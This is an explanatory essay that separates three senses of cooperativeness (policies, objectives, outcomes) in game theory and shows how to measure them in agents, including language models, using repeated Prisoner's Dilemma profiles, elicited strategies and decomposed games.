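# Cooperativeness as a property of policies, objectives or outcomes

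## Three things that can be called cooperative

Researchers who call a person, animal, company or computer program cooperative may be describing its conduct, what it wants, or the results that everybody gets when it takes part. Game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each party's result depends on the choices of the others, has precise terms for all three. It also shows that an agent can be cooperative in one sense but not another. For example, an agent may act cooperatively while being indifferent to everyone else, and the outcome may be disastrous even when an agent taking part wishes everyone well.

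Suppose two agents, A and B, play a game ten times. In each round, each agent chooses to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Both cooperate in all ten rounds. Someone reading this record might say that A plays cooperatively, that A cares how B fares, or that play with A turned out well for both sides. Each remark fits the record, and it would be natural to make all three together.

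These are three different claims, though. The claim that A plays cooperatively covers rounds that never took place, such as what A would have done if B had defected in round four. The claim that A cares about B is about motives, and an agent with no interest in B may have had good reasons of its own to cooperate ten times. Only the claim about the result is limited to what the record contains, and it describes A and B together.

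### The game

The game in this example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, which two scientists at the Rand Corporation invented about 1950. A player's payoff is the number that player receives at the end of a round. In *The Evolution of Cooperation*, the political scientist Axelrod describes a form of the game with payoffs of $5, $3, $1 and $0. In each cell of the table, A's payoff comes first.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
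|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In one Prisoner's Dilemma, A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating if B cooperates. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and nothing by cooperating. A therefore does better by defecting whatever B does, and the same holds for B. Yet if both defect, they get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Such games are social dilemmas, in which each player gains by acting selfishly although all would be better off if none did. *The psychology of social dilemmas* (Van Lange, Joireman and colleagues, 2013) also includes some games in which selfishness is only sometimes tempting, but the Prisoner's Dilemma is the standard case.

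Players who meet once play a one-shot game. Players who meet repeatedly and can remember what happened play a repeated game, and repetition changes what a selfish player should do. Defecting in round one may bring a payoff of 5 now but greatly reduce later payoffs if the other player responds by defecting. As Axelrod explains, it matters whether the players know when the game will end. In a known last round, defecting can't affect future rounds, so a selfish player defects. Both players can foresee this, which removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. This argument depends on a known last round, so it doesn't apply when nobody knows which round will be the last.

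If A knew that round ten was the last, it gave up 2 points by cooperating in that round, with nothing to gain later. That is some evidence of a motive other than self-interest (or of a failure to think it through). If A did not know, its choice in round ten is no stronger evidence of its motive than its choice in round one.

### Four policies

A policy, also called a strategy in game theory, is an agent's rule for acting after every possible history of play. In a one-shot game, a policy is just a choice of action or a probability for each action. In a repeated game it is much larger, because it must include an action for situations that may never arise. Four simple policies are enough for most examples. *Always cooperate* and *always defect* ignore the history. *Tit for tat* cooperates in the first round, then copies the other player's previous move. *Grim* cooperates until the other player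 defects, then defects forever.

The differences show up against two co-players. One cooperates in all ten rounds, and the other defects only in round three, whatever the policy does. The totals below give the policy's payoff over the ten rounds, then the co-player's.

| Policy | Co-player always cooperates | Co-player defects only in round three |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 30, 30 | 27, 32 |
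| Always defect | 50, 0 | 46, 1 |
| Tit for tat | 30, 30 | 29, 29 |
| Grim | 30, 30 | 41, 11 |

Against the steady cooperator, three of the four policies produce the same record, the one given at the start of this section. Their records differ if the co-player defects once. Always cooperate keeps cooperating, so the co-player finishes ahead. Tit for tat defects once in return and then goes back to cooperating, so the two finish with equal scores. Grim defects in all seven remaining rounds, earning 5 points in each, while the co-player, who has gone back to cooperating, earns nothing.

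A policy's off-path behaviour is what it would do after histories that did not occur in the recorded play. Before round one there is one possible history, the empty one. Before round two there are four, since each player may have cooperated or defected, and before round three there are sixteen. Over ten rounds this adds up to 349,525 histories, and a policy assigns an action to every one of them. Many of these could arise only if A departed from its own policy. If that policy is deterministic, excluding them leaves 1,023 histories, and the record of mutual cooperation shows what A does after ten of them.

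### Three definitions

Take the policy first. Write H for the set of all histories, and π for A's policy, a map that assigns an action to each history h in H. (Where the agent chooses at random, the map assigns probabilities.) In its simplest form the definition is this:

*A is cooperative if π(h) = cooperate for every history h in which nobody has yet defected.*

Axelrod calls such a policy "nice", meaning that it is never the first to defect. Always cooperate, tit for tat and grim all meet this definition, while always defect fails it in round one. Grim is arguably not cooperative, and a definition could exclude it by also requiring the agent to return to cooperation once its co-player has done so, as tit for tat does. A stricter definition could require cooperation after every history, and always cooperate is the only policy that meets it. These definitions disagree about what cooperative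 conduct is, but they all depend only on the map from histories to actions, not on why the agent follows it.

An objective is the utility function that the agent's choices serve, that is, a rule that gives a number to each possible result according to how much the agent values it. Let x be A's own payoff and y be B's. The simplest function that allows for concern about others is

U(x, y) = x + w·y,

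where the welfare weight w is the value that A places on one unit of B's payoff relative to one unit of its own. A selfish agent has w = 0, and an agent with equal concern for both has w = 1. The definition is then a condition on U:

*A is cooperative if w > 0.*

Van Lange and colleagues describe the psychology in similar terms. On their account, people transform the payoffs a situation offers them into "effective" payoffs, which are closer to what they act on. One way they do this is by weighting their own result, the other person's, and equality between the two. With w = 1, mutual cooperation in the transformed dilemma is worth 6 to A, mutual defection 2, and either mixed result 5, so cooperating is better for A whatever B does.

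The condition on w does not refer to actions, so an agent can satisfy it and never cooperate. Take an agent with w = 0.1, which cares about B a little. In a one-shot game, it values mutual cooperation at 3.3 and defecting against a cooperator at 5, so it defects if it expects B to cooperate. It also defects if it expects B to defect, because it then values cooperating at 0.5 and defecting at 1.1. This agent is still cooperative by the definition above. A stricter threshold for w would solve the problem in this game, but the right threshold depends on the payoffs, so it would not carry over to others.

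Outcomes are the payoffs that all players actually receive. They form a list with one entry for each player, a payoff vector, and the whole list depends on everyone's policies together. For two players one can write it as (x, y) = F(π, σ), where σ is B's policy and F is the process of playing the game. The simplest condition is that the players leave nothing on the table:

*The outcome is cooperative if x + y is as large as the game allows.*

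In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, the largest total is 6 a round, or 60 over ten rounds, and the record reaches it. For many purposes, a weaker condition would also be enough, that every player does better than under mutual defection. Both conditions apply to the payoff vector, which belongs to no single player. Two copies of tit for tat earn a total of 60 in ten rounds, while tit for tat and always defect earn 9 and 14, a total of 23. Tit for tat is the same policy in both cases, with the same response to every history. Calling A cooperative because of an outcome therefore requires a further step, from a result that two policies produced to a judgment about one of them.

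### Where the usages came from

The word "cooperation" already had several meanings when experimental psychologists first took it up. Deutsch (1948), in *The Effects of Cooperation and Competition upon Group Process*, the doctoral thesis behind his better-known 1949 article, began by collecting definitions from earlier writers. The anthropologist Margaret Mead had defined cooperation as working together to one end, which concerns conduct. Helen Block Lewis's criterion was a reduction in the demands of the ego, which concerns motive. May and Doob distinguished cooperation by the fact that all or nearly all participants could attain the end they sought, which is closer to a statement about outcomes.

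Deutsch distinguished cooperation from competition by how people's goals are linked. In a cooperative situation each person can reach his goal only if the others can reach theirs, and he called such goals "promotively interdependent". In a competitive situation one person's success prevents the others, to some degree, from reaching their goals. To test the effects of each situation, he formed ten groups of five psychology students, who solved puzzles and discussed problems in human relations for three hours a week over six weeks. He matched the groups in pairs on their first week's discussion and tossed a coin to decide which of each pair would be cooperative. Students in the cooperative groups learned that their group would compete with four others and that all its members would receive the same grade. In the competitive groups each student's grade depended on how he ranked against the other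 four in his group. The cooperative groups coordinated their efforts more, produced more per unit of time and were friendlier, though Deutsch found no significant difference in how much their members learned.

This is partly the origin of the objective-based definition, since it moves attention from what people do to what they want. But a shared grade is a fact about the situation. A student who cares only about his own grade still has every reason to help the others when they all receive the same grade, even though his welfare weight may well be zero. Deutsch saw that the situation alone does not determine what a person is like, and he remarks in a footnote that someone who is in a cooperative relation to others without perceiving it is not cooperative. The idea of measuring the weight itself, by offering people choices between payoffs for themselves and for someone else, owes more to work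 such as Messick and McClintock's in 1968.

The policy-based usage comes most clearly from computer tournaments. *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) reported a contest in which entrants, most of them experts in game theory, submitted decision rules that played the repeated game against one another. Tit for tat won, and won again in a second, larger tournament. The entries were short programs with no feelings towards one another, so only the rules themselves could be classified, by whether they ever defected first, how readily they retaliated, and whether they cooperated again afterwards. Axelrod concluded that cooperation does not require altruism, because a rule of reciprocity can elicit it even from an egoist. Research on learning agents also focused on policies. For example, Leibo and colleagues (2017) classed the policies that agents had learned by trial and error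 as cooperative or defecting.

The field of cooperative AI brought more attention to outcomes. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) describes a problem of cooperation as any situation in which agents could improve their joint welfare but cannot easily do so.

### What an agent can do and what it tends to do

A separate distinction is between capabilities, which are things a system can do, and propensities, which are things it tends to do. An agent may be well able to deceive, for example, but hardly ever do it. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds work in this field, asks specifically for definitions and measures of propensities in its call for research proposals, *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities*. Its examples include vengefulness, spite and attachment to some idea of fairness.

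A policy is a full description of an agent's propensities, and a welfare weight is one thing that can explain them. Outcomes also depend on capabilities. A well-intentioned agent may misjudge what its co-player will do and leave both worse off, so a low joint payoff does not show whether the agent lacked the will or the skill to cooperate. High payoffs are ambiguous in the same way. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* warns that language models may appear to cooperate in such games because they are poor at pursuing any goal, in which case their cooperation would give false reassurance about more competent successors. The evidence for that warning concerned models of 2024, but the inference is sound for any agent whose competence the tester has not checked. If an agent cannot work out that defecting would give it a higher payoff, ten rounds of cooperation are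 weak evidence of what it would do if it could.

None of the definitions is generally accepted. *Cooperative Agents*, a unit of the Cooperative AI Foundation's course for newcomers, describes the search for a formal definition as "an ongoing area of research". Students must write their own definition near the start of the unit and a new one partway through. *Agent Properties for Multi-Agent Safety*, a 2026 conference paper, proposes studying both properties that an agent shows in isolation and properties that appear only when it interacts with other agents, which leaves room for more than one kind of definition.

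The Cooperative AI Foundation's course asks students to imagine choosing between an AI assistant that always puts the common good first and one that does what is best for its user. The course suggests that most people would choose the one that bargains well for them. The foundation's call for proposals also distinguishes cooperativeness from pure altruism, since few people would deploy an agent that keeps cooperating while others take advantage of it. The call seeks propensities that lead to mutually beneficial outcomes even when exploitative agents are present. An assistant that cares only about its user could meet that description if it followed a policy like tit for tat, but it would not be cooperative under the objective-based definition.

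## Scoring a policy from play

To score a policy from records of play, a tester has to decide which actions count as cooperative, work out how the agent responds to its co-player's moves, and set up games that produce the histories the score depends on.

### Deciding which actions are cooperative

In a matrix game, where the players' choices and payoffs fit in a table, one of the actions usually carries the label "cooperate". The label is right only if the payoffs have a certain structure, which Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, set out as a list of inequalities. Let R be each player's payoff when both cooperate, and P the payoff when both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T and the cooperator gets S. The game is a social dilemma if

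R > P, R > S, 2R > T + S, and either T > R or P > S.

The first two conditions make mutual cooperation better for a player than mutual defection or being exploited. The third makes it better than taking turns exploiting each other. The last gives a player a reason to defect, which can be greed (T > R), fear that the co-player will defect (P > S), or both. Players have both reasons in the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, only greed in Chicken, and only fear in Stag Hunt. A selfish player in a Stag Hunt will therefore cooperate if it expects its co-player to, which makes a cooperation rate that mixes Stag Hunts with Prisoner's Dilemmas hard to interpret.

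This kind of mixing is easy to do by accident when the game is presented as a story. For *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models*, Chan, Riché and Clifton (2023) paid crowdworkers to write everyday scenarios with the structure of a Prisoner's Dilemma, and had a version of GPT-3 write others. Each scenario had to come with an explanation of why both parties would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection and why each would still gain by defecting. They rejected 34 of the 80 human-written scenarios, many of which turned out to be Chicken or Stag Hunt. Three hired contractors checked 400 scenarios written by the model and rejected 264. When Chan and colleagues reviewed 20 of the Prisoner's Dilemmas themselves, they put the contractors' false-positive rate at 0.85, though they counted any disagreement on any question. Current models may well write better scenarios.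 The behavioural results are certainly dated. The larger GPT-3 models that followed instructions tended to cooperate, whereas *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that recent models consistently defect in one-shot dilemmas. But anyone who tests an agent with stories still has to check the payoffs in each one.

Richer games have no action called "cooperate". In Gathering, one of two video games that Leibo and colleagues built, two players collect apples worth one point each. Either player can also fire a beam, which earns no points itself, and a player hit twice drops out for a set time, leaving all the apples to the other. In Wolfpack, two wolves chase their prey, and when one touches it, every wolf within a certain radius receives a reward, which is larger if both are there. A single action in these games, such as a step to the left, is neither cooperative nor selfish,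 so Leibo and colleagues apply the labels to whole policies.

Leibo and colleagues begin with a behavioural metric. For Gathering, it is the number of times a player fires its beam divided by the time both players are in the game. For Wolfpack, it is the average number of wolves present at a capture. Two thresholds sort policies into a cooperative set and a defecting set, and policies that score between them belong to neither. In cross-play, meaning games between different agents, the experimenter draws policies from the two sets, plays them against each other in every combination and averages the rewards until the figures settle. The averages fill a two-by-two table, the empirical payoff matrix, which gives values for R, S, T and P. If these values satisfy the social dilemma inequalities, the game is a social dilemma and the labels on the two sets are reasonable. Most of the dilemmas they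 found in Gathering were Prisoner's Dilemmas, while Wolfpack also produced Chicken and Stag Hunt.

In their own experiments, though, they sorted agents into the two sets by where the agents had trained. For Gathering, agents trained with plentiful apples and short removals went into the cooperative set, and those trained with scarce apples and long removals went into the defecting set. Someone testing an unfamiliar agent has only the metric, which can mislead. Hitting a moving rival is difficult, and agents with larger neural networks fired more often in Gathering, so a low firing rate may mean either that an agent is peaceful or that it never learned to aim.

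Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, avoid choosing a metric by hand. They train two reference policies through self-play, meaning games between copies of the same agent. To get a cooperative policy, they reward each copy with the sum of both players' payoffs. To get a defecting one, they reward each copy with its own payoff alone. They then judge a co-player's moves by comparison with the cooperative policy:

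d = Q(s, a) − Q(s, a\*)

Here s is the current state of the game, a is the action the co-player took, and a\* is the action the cooperative policy would have taken. Q is the co-player's expected payoff if both players follow the cooperative policy after that action. When d is positive, it is the amount the co-player gained by departing from cooperation. Lerer and Peysakhovich built an agent that adds up these gains, punishes the co-player once the total passes a threshold, and then returns to cooperation.

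The running total could also be used to score someone else's policy. This has an advantage over counting actions, because an agent that cooperates in an unfamiliar but equally good way has a total of zero. However, the score's standard is based on outcomes, since the reference policy counts as cooperative only because it maximises joint payoff. Lerer and Peysakhovich call this criterion natural for the symmetric games they study, but note that people also care about how the joint payoff is shared.

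### A profile in place of a rate

Once the actions have labels, the simplest score is the share of an agent's moves that were cooperative. That share depends heavily on who else is playing. In a ten-round game, tit for tat cooperates in every round against a copy of itself, but only in the first against an agent that always defects.

A conditional profile removes much of this dependence. It consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening round and one for each of the four possible results of the previous round. In the table, the agent's move comes first, so CD means that the agent cooperated and its co-player defected.

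| Policy | Opening | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tit for tat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Grim | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Forgiver | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move if that move earned 5 or 3, and changes it otherwise. Forgiver defects only in the round after its co-player exploits it.

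To compute a profile from records, one groups the decisions after the opening round by the result of the previous round and finds the share of cooperations in each group. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) reports such profiles for language models in seven tournaments of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with the same payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each match had a fixed chance of ending after every round, and the models knew that chance. Most of the tournaments pitted two models against ten classic strategies. The last one had three models, a program that tried to infer its co-player's strategy, and a player that moved at random.

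| Model (last tournament) | All moves | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.958 | 0.987 | 0.626 | 0.647 | 0.397 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.957 | 0.996 | 0.473 | 0.323 | 0.163 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.925 | 0.992 | 0.091 | 0.159 | 0.151 |

Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini have indistinguishable overall cooperation rates, and Gemini 2.5 Flash is close behind. The rates are high because all three models almost always continue mutual cooperation, and most rounds followed a round of mutual cooperation. The models differ in what they do after somebody defects. Gemini cooperated about one time in eleven after being exploited, while Claude did so more than half the time. Claude was also twice as likely as GPT-4o mini to cooperate after exploiting a co-player.

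An agent's profile can still vary with its co-players. In an earlier tournament with the same 10% chance of ending, where most of the co-players were classic strategies, GPT-4o mini cooperated only 15.5% of the time after being exploited, against 47.3% in the last tournament. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament once, so part of the gap may be chance. But the models could see up to twenty earlier moves, and a model may reasonably treat a first defection after fifteen friendly rounds differently from a tenth defection in a row. The profile counts both as CD, because it reduces a policy to five numbers by assuming that only the last round matters. If a policy also depends on earlier rounds, each number is an average over the longer histories those co-players produced.

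### Histories that ordinary play does not reach

If tit for tat, grim and always cooperate each play a copy of themselves, all three records show unbroken mutual cooperation. We can estimate only the first two of the profile's five numbers from these records. More self-play adds only rounds that follow mutual cooperation, so even unlimited data of this kind could not distinguish the three policies, a problem statisticians call a failure of identification.

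A scripted co-player, called a test partner, can produce the missing histories. Suppose one test partner defects only in round three, and another defects in rounds three and four. The table shows what each policy does in rounds four and five.

| Policy | Partner defects once | Partner defects twice |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | C, C | C, C |
| Tit for tat | D, C | D, D |
| Grim | D, D | D, D |
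| Win-stay, lose-shift | D, D | D, C |
| Forgiver | D, C | D, C |

The single defection distinguishes always cooperate, tit for tat and grim, as in the earlier example. The tester needs the second script to distinguish grim from win-stay, lose-shift, because those two differ only after both players have defected. If the number of rounds is fixed, the tester should hide it from the agent and place the defections early, to avoid confusing a response to the defections with a response to the approaching end of the game.

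Short scripts can also fail to distinguish policies. Tit for two tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, plays exactly like always cooperate against a partner that defects once. Behavior can also change late in a long game. Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024), in *Nicer Than Humans*, ran games of a hundred rounds and found that in one test Llama 2 settled into defection after five to ten rounds. It drifted back to full cooperation after the fiftieth round when its prompt included the whole history, but kept defecting when the prompt included only the last ten rounds, a difference that a ten-round test would not have shown.

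Any test partner is also limited, because it controls only its own move in each round. An agent that never defects will never produce DC or DD, whatever its partner does. To learn how such an agent would behave after defecting, the tester has to override one of the agent's moves or ask it about a hypothetical case.

Researchers differ in how many partners they use. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) uses thirteen scripted strategies in its cooperation games, partly so that every model faces the same opponents. Singh (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, used 240, along with partners that changed strategy mid-game. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), who studied which strategies win in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, point out that conclusions drawn from a few arbitrary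 opponents may not generalise. A large set helps with this problem, but for a profile, the number of partners matters less than whether play with them reaches every cell often enough to measure it.

The Wilson interval is a standard way to bound a probability estimated from counts, such as how often an agent cooperates in a given situation. If all n observations agree, the lower bound is n/(n + z²), where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Ten cooperations in ten visits to a cell give a lower bound of 10/13.84, or about 0.72. An agent that defected a quarter of the time in that situation would still cooperate ten times in a row about once in eighteen attempts. Raising the bound to 0.95 takes 73 visits without a defection. The opening move is especially slow to measure because each match supplies only one, and a single cooperative opening gives a lower bound of 0.21. The formula assumes that visits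 are independent. Visits within one match usually aren't, because the agent may be responding to the whole match so far, so the true uncertainty is often larger.

In a tournament where each match had a 75% chance of ending after every round, GPT-4o mini cooperated in 95.7% of its moves, which Payne and Alloui-Cros describe as "pure, unconditional cooperation". The average match lasted about 1.3 rounds, so most of those moves were openings. The model retaliated five times after being exploited, and its reported cooperation rate of 0.167 in that situation implies that it had six chances. The Wilson interval for one cooperation in six runs from 0.03 to 0.56. The cells for DC and DD are empty. The data support the claim that GPT-4o mini opened cooperatively when matches were likely to end soon, but its retaliation shows that its cooperation was not unconditional.

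### Asking for the policy

If an agent can answer questions, a tester can ask what it would do after each result instead of having it play. Experimenters call this strategy elicitation. In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) described the game to each model, using the neutral labels L and R in place of "cooperate" and "defect". They asked fifty times for an opening move and fifty times for a move after each of the four results. The table gives the number of cooperative answers out of fifty for four of the models.

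| Model | Opening | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41 | 50 | 0 | 1 | 21 |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50 | 50 | 13 | 49 | 28 |

Claude's answers matched Forgiver, and GPT-4o's matched grim. Gemini leaned towards win-stay, lose-shift, and the fifth model, GPT-5, fell between that policy and Forgiver. Pal and colleagues also had the models play themselves and one another in games of at least ten rounds, and all fifteen pairings produced unbroken cooperation. From those records alone, nobody could have told the five models apart. The difference between them could matter to a co-player who defects once by mistake, since grim then defects for the rest of the game. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the older GPT-4 did this in actual play, switching permanently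 to defection after one bad experience even if its co-player cooperated from then on.

Elicitation also has weaknesses. The model answers questions about rounds it did not play, and it may act differently in a real game. Its answers can also depend on how many past rounds the prompt describes. When Pal and colleagues described the last two rounds instead of one, Claude Sonnet 4 defected after mutual cooperation when its co-player had exploited it in the round before that, a pattern that a one-round profile cannot represent. Llama 3.3, whose answers in the table are fairly forgiving, switched to grim as soon as the prompt gave a probability that the game would end after each round, even if it was only 1%. And because the settings made the models' output nearly deterministic, fifty identical answers are closer to one answer repeated than to fifty independent observations. They show that the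 model is consistent on that prompt, but a tester who wants to generalise also has to vary the wording.

### Fitting strategies to existing records

Elicitation is no help with records that already exist, or with agents that can't answer questions. For such cases the economists Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette developed strategy-frequency estimation, originally to find out which strategies people use in laboratory games. The researcher draws up a list of candidate strategies and assumes that each player follows one of them, with occasional mistakes. Let β be the probability that a player makes the move its strategy prescribes. If m of a player's n moves agree with candidate k, the probability of those moves under that candidate is

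L = βᵐ(1 − β)ⁿ⁻ᵐ.

The method then searches for each candidate's share of the population and the value of β that make all the players' records together most probable.

Suppose an agent plays C, C, C, D, C against a partner who defects only in round three. All five moves agree with tit for tat. Four agree with always cooperate, which would not have retaliated in round four, and four with grim, which would have kept defecting in round five. If β is 0.95, the record is 0.95/0.05 = 19 times as probable under tit for tat as under either of the others. If both players had cooperated throughout, the record would have been equally probable under all three candidates, and any division of the estimated shares among them would have fit it equally well. The method therefore needs histories in which the candidates would have moved differently.

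The method's estimates also depend on the list of candidate strategies. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) describes an experiment that used the method to compare learning algorithms with people. When the algorithms kept the same partner, they rarely used grim, and sustained cooperation through win-stay, lose-shift and a related cycling strategy that people hardly ever use. If a researcher had used a list from the human experiments that lacked those two strategies, the method would have matched the algorithms to the closest human strategies, even if the fit was poor. The method estimates shares across a population, so applying it to a single agent requires another choice. One option is to treat each match as a separate player, so that the shares describe how often the agent behaves like each candidate.

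### Defining cooperation by what a policy guarantees

A profile describes an agent but doesn't establish whether it is cooperative. Requiring high numbers in certain cells would favor the policy "always cooperate" over all others, even though co-players can exploit it. Game theorists have instead tried to define a cooperative policy by what it guarantees against every possible co-player.

In *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Akin (2012) studies agents that respond only to the previous round, and judges them by their average payoffs in an infinitely repeated game. He calls an agent's policy "good" if the agent always cooperates after mutual cooperation, and if a co-player can average at least R, the payoff for mutual cooperation, only when both players average exactly R. Extortionate policies, which are designed to score higher than their co-players, fail the first condition because they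 sometimes defect after mutual cooperation.

The second condition appears to require a test against every co-player there could be. Akin proves that for agents of this kind it comes down to two inequalities. Let p with a subscript be the probability of cooperating after that result. Then an agent that always cooperates after CC is good exactly when

(T − R)/(R − S) · p_DC < 1 − p_CD and (T − R)/(R − P) · p_DD < 1 − p_CD.

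He excludes the policy that repeats its own last move forever. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the fractions are 2/3 and 1. The right-hand side is the chance that the agent retaliates after being exploited. The lower this chance, the lower the limit on how readily the agent may return to cooperation. Tit for tat and grim satisfy both inequalities, but always cooperate satisfies neither because it never retaliates.

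Forgiver passes the first test, but the two sides of the second are equal, at 1. Against always defect, it alternates between cooperating and defecting, so the defector gets 5 and 1 by turns, an average of 3, while Forgiver averages 0.5. The defector does exactly as well as it would by cooperating, so it has no reason to stop. Claude Sonnet 4's answers to Pal and colleagues have the same property. Llama 3.3's answers pass both tests despite its generosity, with 0.65 and 0.56, both below 0.74. Claude 3 Haiku's profile from the last tournament in Payne and Alloui-Cros fails both, with 0.43 and 0.40, both above 0.37. If those response rates held against any co-player, one that always defected would average about 3.06 a round, slightly more than it could get by cooperating. That assumption is doubtful, given how much GPT-4o mini's profile changed with its co-players.

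A tester can also use Akin's result to choose partners. If an agent always continues mutual cooperation and sometimes retaliates, but is not good, at least one of two scripted partners will average R or more against it while holding the agent below R. One always defects. The other defects after mutual cooperation and cooperates after any other result. These two partners are enough to expose the fault if the game is long and the agent responds only to the last round. An agent with a longer memory could pass both tests and still be vulnerable to a subtler partner.

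Being good in Akin's sense mainly means not being exploited, and a good agent can still exploit others. Grim is good, but against the second test partner it ends up defecting forever while the partner cooperates, so Grim gets 5 per round and the partner gets 0. Akin also discusses a narrower class, the compliers, which can't do this because either both players average R or both average less. With the present payoffs, one complier always cooperates after mutual cooperation or after exploiting its partner, cooperates a sixth of the time after being exploited, and cooperates a third of the time after mutual defection. Against always defect, it averages about 0.7 and the defector about 2.1, so both do worse than under mutual cooperation, and the agent loses more than the defector.

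The related terms "partner" and "rival" come from work by Christian Hilbe, Arne Traulsen and Karl Sigmund. In the version that Pal and colleagues use, a partner fully cooperates with a copy of itself, and no co-player can earn more against it than the copy does. A rival never earns less than its co-player, whatever strategy the co-player uses. A strategy that always defects is a rival, so being a rival has little to do with cooperativeness. However, a strategy can be both a partner and a rival. Murase and Baek (2020), in *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity*, searched the deterministic strategies that remember three rounds and found that a tiny fraction are both.

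Whether an agent is a partner depends on the game as well as the agent. Pal and colleagues computed the long-run payoffs of the five elicited policies and found that all five models were partners in a game that never ends. When the game had a 1% chance of ending after each round, only GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 were still partners, even though the policies were the same.

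## Estimating an objective from one-shot choices

In the 1960s several psychologists came to doubt that choices in the Prisoner's Dilemma revealed what players wanted. A player may defect to get the most for itself or to finish ahead of the other player. It may cooperate to get the highest joint total, or because it hopes the other player will cooperate in return in later rounds. Playing the game only once removes that last motive, but still doesn't show which motive led a player to defect.

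Dean Pruitt and, slightly later, Messick and McClintock (1968) independently proposed the same remedy, the decomposed game. A player picks one of several allocations, each of which gives a stated amount to the player and a stated amount to someone else. Here is an example with three options.

| Option | To self | To other | Joint total | Lead over other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
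| L | 6 | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| M | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |

A player who wants the most for itself picks L. One who wants to finish as far ahead as possible picks K, and one who wants the largest joint total picks M.

According to Keiffer and Deutsch's *The Effects of Strategy and Reward Structure on the Development of Cooperation*, Pruitt also objected that the Prisoner's Dilemma attaches payoffs to combinations of actions, whereas in ordinary life people more often see value in each person's action by itself. He therefore split the matrix so that each choice gives a fixed amount to the player who makes it and a fixed amount to the other player. A player's payoff is the sum of what the two choices give them. A Prisoner's Dilemma can be split this way only if T + S = R + P. The payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 don't meet this condition, but they do if we lower T from 5 to 4. The new matrix can be split in any number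 of ways, including these three.

| Version | Cooperating gives self, other | Defecting gives self, other |
|---|---|---|
| Gift | 0, 3 | 1, 0 |
| Mixed | 2, 1 | 3, −2 |
| Theft | 3, 0 | 4, −3 |

In every version, a player who cooperates instead of defecting gives up 1 and leaves the other player 3 better off. An agent that values only the final payoffs would therefore choose the same way in all of them. But Pruitt's subjects cooperated more in two of his three decomposed versions than in the original matrix, and less in the third. Keiffer and Deutsch tested three versions of their own, one of which drew significantly more cooperation than any other game they tried when the programmed partner always cooperated. They had only six subjects for each pairing of game and program, and the games lasted thirty rounds, so the size of the effect in a single choice is uncertain. Still, a weight estimated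 from one presentation of a game may not hold for another.

### What one act of cooperation shows

Suppose A's utility is again x + w·y, its own payoff plus w times B's. A plays the standard matrix once and believes B will cooperate with probability q.

Cooperating costs A 2 points if B cooperates (3 instead of 5) and 1 point if B defects (0 instead of 1). The expected cost is 2q + (1 − q) = 1 + q. Cooperating also raises B's payoff by 3 if B cooperates (3 instead of 0) and by 4 if B defects (5 instead of 1), an expected gain of 3q + 4(1 − q) = 4 − q. A cooperates if the gain to B, multiplied by w, is at least as large as the cost, which means

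w ≥ (1 + q)/(4 − q).

| A's belief that B cooperates (q) | Smallest w at which A cooperates |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.43 |
| 0.75 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 0.67 |

If we don't know what A believed, one act of cooperation shows only that w is at least 1/4, and one defection shows only that w is at most 2/3. Between those values, A may do either, depending on what it expects B to do. With w = 0.4, for example, A cooperates if it thinks B's chance of cooperating is below about 43%, and defects if it thinks the chance is higher. So two agents with the same concern for others can make opposite choices, and the one that defects may be the one that expects more cooperation from its partner.

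A's belief about B's choice matters here because the matrix does not satisfy T + S = R + P. If T is lowered to 4, cooperating lowers A's payoff by 1 and raises B's by 3 whatever B does, so the threshold is 1/3 for every q. A tester who must use the standard matrix has to measure A's belief or fix it, most simply by telling A what B has already done. Asking A to choose once when told that B cooperated and once when told that B defected gives four possible results.

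| If B has cooperated, A | If B has defected, A | What this shows |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | w ≥ 2/3 |
| Defects | Cooperates | 1/4 ≤ w ≤ 2/3 |
| Defects | Defects | w ≤ 1/4 |
| Cooperates | Defects | No value of w fits |

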